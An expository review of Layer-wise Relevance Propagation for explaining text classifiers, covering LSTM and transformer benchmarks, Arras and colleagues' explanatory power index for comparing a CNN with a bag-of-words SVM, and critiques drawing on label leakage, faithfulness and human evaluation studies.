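In 2017 Arras extended LRP to the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word and stores information about earlier words. An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each signal passes. The proportional rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it doesn't cover these products. Arras and colleagues gave all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate had already affected the size of the product in the forward pass.

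They tested the rule on 1,849 sentences from film reviews, deleting up to five words from each. LRP again beat SA and random deletion, and SA again did worse than random when they deleted the lowest-scoring words first. A variant that shared out the biases, as the newsgroup papers had done, performed slightly worse, so they preferred to leave the biases out.

The LSTM is also where LRP outperforms gradient × input. Poerner and colleagues found that, on spliced newsgroup posts, LRP with Arras's gate rule scored 79% and gradient × input scored 59%. The gradient's length scored 25%, barely above the 22% expected by chance.

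The 2019 paper by Arras and colleagues was her first to include gradient × input in a deletion test. They deleted up to three words from each film-review sentence and rescaled the changes in accuracy so that random deletion scored 0 and the better of two occlusion methods scored 100.

| Method | Correctly classified, highest scores first | Misclassified, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (change in probability) | 100 | 100 |
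| LRP with Arras's gate rule | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| SA | 35 | −18 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

LRP nearly matched occlusion on the correctly classified sentences with one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion needs a separate pass for every word. The other versions of LRP in the comparison used different gate rules, and none scored above 15 in either column. The gate rule therefore accounts for much of the result. Ancona and colleagues had ranked LRP below gradient × input in a deletion test on an LSTM, but Arras and her co-authors reject that result because the test used ordinary gradients to pass relevance through the gates, which breaks conservation.

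The same paper shows that removing inputs can fail to identify the ones that matter. Arras and her colleagues trained tiny LSTMs to pick two marked numbers from a sequence and subtract the second from the first, so they knew which inputs mattered. LRP placed 99.3% of the relevance on those two numbers and gradient × input placed 98.3%, but occlusion, which scores inputs by removing them, placed only 25.4%. The researchers think removing a number made the networks' output unreliable because every training sequence had contained both. Deletion tests also remove inputs, so they can mislead for the same reason.

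Occlusion worked almost perfectly when the task was addition. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic seems to depend little on word order, since the BoW/SVM does it as well as the CNNs. The newsgroup deletion tests are therefore probably more trustworthy than similar tests on tasks where order matters.

### Transformers

For her 2025 benchmark, Arras replaced deletion with a task where it is known which word the explanation should identify. A language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, as in "the children with the telescope are home", and a good explanation should point to the subject, "children". Arras and colleagues built about 29,000 examples from real sentences, using an automatic parser to identify the subjects. They computed explanations for the difference between the model's scores for the two verb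 forms, and used only examples that the model got right.

The comparison included AttnLRP, a version of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues developed for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers use attention weights to set how much each token draws on the others. The older LRP rule for transformers treats these weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes relevance back through them. ALTI-Logit, by Ferrando and colleagues, is another method that divides up the output score. The table shows the share of examples in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

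| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | .775 | .705 | .884 |
| LRP | .688 | .738 | .690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | .867 | .690 |
| Plain gradient | .775 | .592 | .283 |
| Gradient × input | .292 | .262 | .365 |
| Chance | .080 | .277 | .241 |

Gradient × input performs slightly below chance on GPT2-small. The better of two versions of the plain gradient (one of them SA) ties with AttnLRP and beats the older LRP rule on BERT-base, but is barely better than chance on Llama-3.2-1B. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods differs so much between models with mostly similar components.

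The benchmark assumes that a model uses the subject to choose the verb form, but other words can also indicate the correct form. Poerner and colleagues, who had used the same task in 2018, give the example "few if any events in history", where "few" signals a plural. A method that correctly reports which words the model used could therefore score lower. This problem is unlikely to explain the plain gradient's drop from .775 on BERT-base to .283 on Llama-3.2-1B, because both models worked on the same kind of sentence.

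## Do relevance-weighted document vectors show that one classifier is more explainable?

The CNNs and the BoW/SVM sort newsgroup posts about equally well, but Arras and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the CNN is more explainable and therefore "more comprehensible for humans". They first compared the words that LRP highlights for each classifier. Then they combined the word scores into document vectors and measured how well those vectors group posts by topic.

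### Heatmaps and top words

A heatmap colours each word in a post by its relevance, red for positive and blue for negative. Arras and colleagues show heatmaps of one sci.space post that both CNN2 and the BoW/SVM classified correctly. With sci.med as the target class, the BoW/SVM heatmap strongly colours "the", "is" and "of", and shows "sickness", "mental" and "distress" in blue, as evidence against medicine. The CNN2 heatmap colours fewer words, and they relate more closely to the topic. With sci.space as the target, the CNN2 heatmap highlights "weightlessness", which is not in the BoW/SVM's vocabulary.

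Some of the odd colours may come from choices that a linear classifier doesn't require. One is the TFIDF formula, which leaves "the" with some weight. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras and colleagues, 2017), by the same five authors, also applies LRP to a linear SVM but uses the more common factor log(N / n), which is zero for a word that occurs in every document. The blue "sickness" could be a side effect of dividing a negative bias among the post's words. The paper doesn't give the word's weight, so we can't tell whether the word itself lowered the classifier's score for medicine.

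For each target class, Arras and her colleagues computed the relevance of every word in every test post, whatever the post's topic, and listed the twenty highest-scoring words. In the preprint, CNN2's list for sci.space begins with "spacecraft", "orbit", "NASA", "Mars" and "moon". The BoW/SVM's list includes the names "henry", "pat" (seventh) and "nicho" (twentieth). "Nicho" occurs in only nine training posts, all in sci.space. "Pat" occurs in 16 of the twenty groups, but 54.1% of its occurrences are in sci.space. For sci.med, the BoW/SVM's twentieth word is "she", because one test post contains it 18 times.

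The lists suggest that the two classifiers depend on different words. They are little help in judging the explanation method, since Arras and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the LRP and SA lists.

### From word scores to document vectors

The 2016 paper introduced two ways to combine a post's word vectors into one document summary vector. The word-level version multiplies each word's vector by the word's relevance and adds up the results:

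d = Σ R(t) · x(t)

Here x(t) is the vector of the word at position t, R(t) is its relevance, and the sum runs over all positions in the post. The element-wise version weights each number in a word's vector by that number's own relevance:

d(i) = Σ R(i, t) · x(i, t)

In the three-word example, "orbit" has the vector (2, 0.5) and a relevance of 6, so it contributes (12, 3) to the word-level vector. "Ride" has the vector (0, 1) and a relevance of −2, so it contributes (0, −2). "The" contributes nothing, so the sum is (12, 1). In the element-wise version, "orbit" contributes only (12, 0), because all of its relevance belongs to its first number, and the sum is (12, −2).

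The element-wise version leaves out the parts of a word's vector that had no relevance for the class. Arras and her colleagues expected this to help with words that have several meanings. The BoW/SVM has only one version because each word has a single entry. Its document vector lists the relevance scores of the post's words, with zeros for all other words.

Arras and her colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and coloured each post by its true broad topic. For the CNN, element-wise LRP gave the clearest clusters. Element-wise SA and both word-level versions showed some grouping, while unweighted and TFIDF-weighted word vectors showed none. The BoW/SVM's vectors formed a rough cross with either LRP or SA. However, a two-dimensional plot can leave out most of the structure in a space of 70,631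 dimensions.

### The explanatory power index

Arras and her colleagues had ruled out word deletion for comparing the CNN with the BoW/SVM. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues later showed in *Normalized AOPC* (2024) that such comparisons can mislead even when the explanations are exact. They built two linear models with four inputs each, one with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Deleting the inputs in order of their true importance gave a score of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second depends on fewer inputs.

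The explanatory power index (EPI) instead measures how well the document vectors work as input to another classifier. Arras and colleagues consider a model more explainable if its relevance scores are more helpful for a task such as sorting posts by topic. They computed the index in four steps:

1. They calculated relevance for the class that the model predicted, built a summary vector for each test post and scaled it to length one. They left out 25 posts that had at most one word after preprocessing.
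2. They split the vectors randomly into halves. For each vector in one half, they found the K closest vectors in the other half and assigned the most common true topic among them.
3. They repeated this for ten random splits and averaged the accuracy for each K.
4. They reported the accuracy for the best K as the EPI.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Weighting | EPI | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 | 300 | LRP, element-wise | .8076 | 10 |
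| CNN2 | 300 | SA, element-wise | .7993 | 9 |
| CNN2 | 300 | LRP, word-level | .7847 | 8 |
| CNN2 | 300 | SA, word-level | .7767 | 8 |
| Word vectors, no classifier | 300 | TFIDF | .6816 | 1 |
| Word vectors, no classifier | 300 | none | .6208 | 1 |
| BoW/SVM | 70,631 | LRP | .7978 | 14 |
| BoW/SVM | 70,631 | SA | .7837 | 17 |
| Bag of words, no classifier | 70,631 | TFIDF | .7592 | 1 |
| Bag of words, no classifier | 70,631 | none | .6669 | 1 |

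Relevance weighting clearly helps. Element-wise LRP scores 12.6 percentage points more than TFIDF-weighted word vectors, a difference that is significant at the 0.05 level.

The evidence that the CNN is more explainable than the BoW/SVM is much weaker. CNN2's lead is just under one point, or about 37 of the roughly 3,750 posts in a half, and is reported as significant only at the 0.10 level. The lead also depends on using element-wise relevance. With word-level relevance, all three CNNs score 1.3 to 1.9 points below the BoW/SVM. Heatmaps show word-level scores, so the comparison closest to what people would see favours the BoW/SVM.

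### Does the index measure the explanation or the prediction?

The summary vectors start from the model's predicted class, so the index may partly measure whether that prediction was right. Arras and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They call the vectors unsupervised because the true topic isn't used to make them.

As an extreme case, suppose an explanation contained only the predicted class, written as a 1 for that class and a 0 for each of the other nineteen. All posts with the same prediction would have identical vectors. With enough neighbours, the vote would return the most common true topic among those posts, which is normally the predicted one. The EPI would roughly equal the classifier's accuracy of about 80%, even though the explanation would include no words from the post.

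The published values are close to this. The best LRP version's accuracy is higher than the model's own by 0.66 points for CNN1, 0.57 for CNN2 and 0.59 for CNN3, but 0.32 points lower for the BoW/SVM. The 25 missing posts may account for part of the difference for the CNNs. If CNN2 had misclassified all of them, its accuracy on the rest would be 80.46% instead of 80.19%, and about half of the difference would disappear.

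SA's results also suggest that the prediction matters. SA did much worse than LRP in the deletion tests, but here element-wise SA comes within 0.83 points of LRP for CNN2. The gap would probably be larger if the index depended mainly on how well a method identifies words for and against a class.

The element-wise formula shows how the prediction could affect the vectors. Without biases, the relevance of a number in a word vector is the number times the derivative of the class score. The formula multiplies this by the number again, which gives the number's square times the derivative, so the derivative alone determines the sign. The derivative depends on the weights of the predicted class, so posts with the same prediction can get similar patterns of signs even if their words differ. This may be one reason why the element-wise vectors form clearer clusters.

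An independent experiment suggests that the classifier's prediction doesn't always carry over to the document vectors so fully. Xiong and colleagues built word-level LRP vectors from customer complaints about financial products. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled 58.38% of them correctly, compared with 25.74% for unweighted vectors and a validation accuracy of 85.45% for the CNN. On bank reports about customers, however, the LRP vectors reached 100%, while the CNN's validation accuracy was 94.82%. Xiong and colleagues seem to have computed relevance for the true class, which could have given away the answer. But the nearest-neighbour percentages for these reports are all multiples of 1/37, so the test probably used just 37 reports, and unweighted vectors already reached 94.59%.

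Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analyse this kind of leakage for explanations that keep only the highest-scoring inputs. They prove that an explanation computed for the true class can predict that class better than the full input does. An explanation computed for the predicted class cannot do so on average. Arras and her co-authors used the predicted class, so they avoided the more serious error. But an explanation for the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is, because it can leave out evidence against it. Summary vectors also include words with negative scores, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

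Two controls would help settle the question. The first is to compute the EPI of the label-only vectors and report how much higher the EPI of the LRP vectors is. The second is to look only at the roughly 1,490 test posts that CNN2 misclassified. Label-only vectors would almost never give the right topic for these posts, so if LRP vectors often did, they would contain information about the topic beyond the prediction.

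The different vector spaces are a separate problem. In the CNN's 300 dimensions, posts with related words can be close together even if they share no words. In the BoW/SVM's 70,631 dimensions, two posts with no words in common are always the same distance apart, even when they have the same topic. However, TFIDF weighting, which uses no classifier, works better in the larger space (.7592 compared with .6816). Weighting the word2vec vectors by the BoW/SVM's relevance scores could remove the difference in spaces, since both classifiers would then have word-level vectors in the same 300 dimensions.

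### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which convince people. They name Arras's 2016 paper among the works that don't specify which quality they evaluate. They also warn that tests based on correct labels favour plausibility, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do. The EPI is such a test, since it counts how often the neighbours' vote matches a post's true topic.

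The name "henry" occurs mostly in sci.space, so the BoW/SVM can reasonably use it as a sign of that group. Arras and colleagues call such words semantically insignificant and count them against the BoW/SVM. But if the classifier relies on the name, an explanation that leaves it out would be more plausible and less faithful.

CNNs can learn names too. In a study by Poerner and colleagues, LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics when applied to a CNN. Their example post still has its header, which includes the sender's name. Arras and her co-authors removed headers, and their CNN may also be less able to use names because its fixed word2vec vectors may not separate them clearly. If it does rely less on names, that would be a reason to prefer the CNN, but it wouldn't make its explanations more accurate.

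LRP explains the BoW/SVM more faithfully than the CNN. Apart from the shared bias, a word's LRP score in the BoW/SVM is exactly the amount its entry adds to the class score. For the CNN, the scores only approximate the effect of removing a word, as with "orbit" in the three-word example. Because linear models are transparent, *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses them as the reference for checking which evidence language models cite when they explain how they classified a text.

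*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that existing measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations differently.

A later study by Horn, Arras and colleagues suggests that a linear classifier can be explainable enough in practice. They made word clouds of text collections by using LRP with a linear SVM, because it produced results within minutes, while a CNN typically takes hours to train. They recommend a neural network only where it is clearly more accurate, which it was not on the newsgroup posts.

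### What people made of LRP explanations

Neither of Arras's two papers tested explanations on people, though the journal article limits the claim in places. The preprint presents the two-dimensional plots as confirming that the CNN is ahead in "explainability", which the journal article changes to "subjective human interpretability".

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, did run a study with people. They trained CNNs on Amazon product reviews and scientific abstracts, and compared nine ways of selecting evidence from a text. These included LIME, random selection and two versions of LRP, one for single words and one for phrases of two to four words. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, and students and graduates in science and engineering judged the abstracts.

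In one task, participants saw only the top three pieces of evidence and had to guess which class the CNN had predicted. A confident answer scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and an unsure answer scored 0.5 or −0.5. The table shows average scores separately for texts the CNN had classified correctly and texts it had misclassified.

| Evidence shown | Reviews, correct | Reviews, incorrect | Abstracts, correct | Abstracts, incorrect |
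|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | .74 | .64 | .75 | .64 |
| LRP, phrases | .45 | .08 | .49 | .39 |
| LRP, words | .26 | −.01 | .36 | .16 |
| Random phrases | .13 | .12 | .32 | .25 |
| Random words | .10 | .02 | .09 | .04 |

Single words chosen by LRP helped people much less than those chosen by LIME. On the abstracts as a whole, they did slightly worse than random phrases. For one product review that the CNN had classified as positive with little confidence, the top three LRP words were "are", "not" and "6". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore advise showing LRP's top words together with the words around them. A heatmap of the full post includes this context, unlike a list of top words.

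Another task, closer to the question of which classifier to prefer, had participants compare highlights from a good CNN and a worse one and choose the model that seemed more reasonable. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. On abstracts that both CNNs had classified correctly, LRP phrases scored highest, but only .24.

LRP phrases scored .17, the highest of the nine methods, on abstracts the CNN was unsure about. Participants saw evidence for and against the predicted class and guessed the true one. In one case, the CNN had wrongly chosen physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". This led a participant to correctly choose computer science with high confidence.

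The study also casts some doubt on the idea that sparse explanations are easier to understand, which Arras and colleagues give as an advantage of the CNN's heatmaps. When two explanations were about equally meaningful, participants tended to prefer the one with more highlighted passages. They saw no explanations of a linear classifier, so the study can't show whether people would find the BoW/SVM harder to understand than the CNN.
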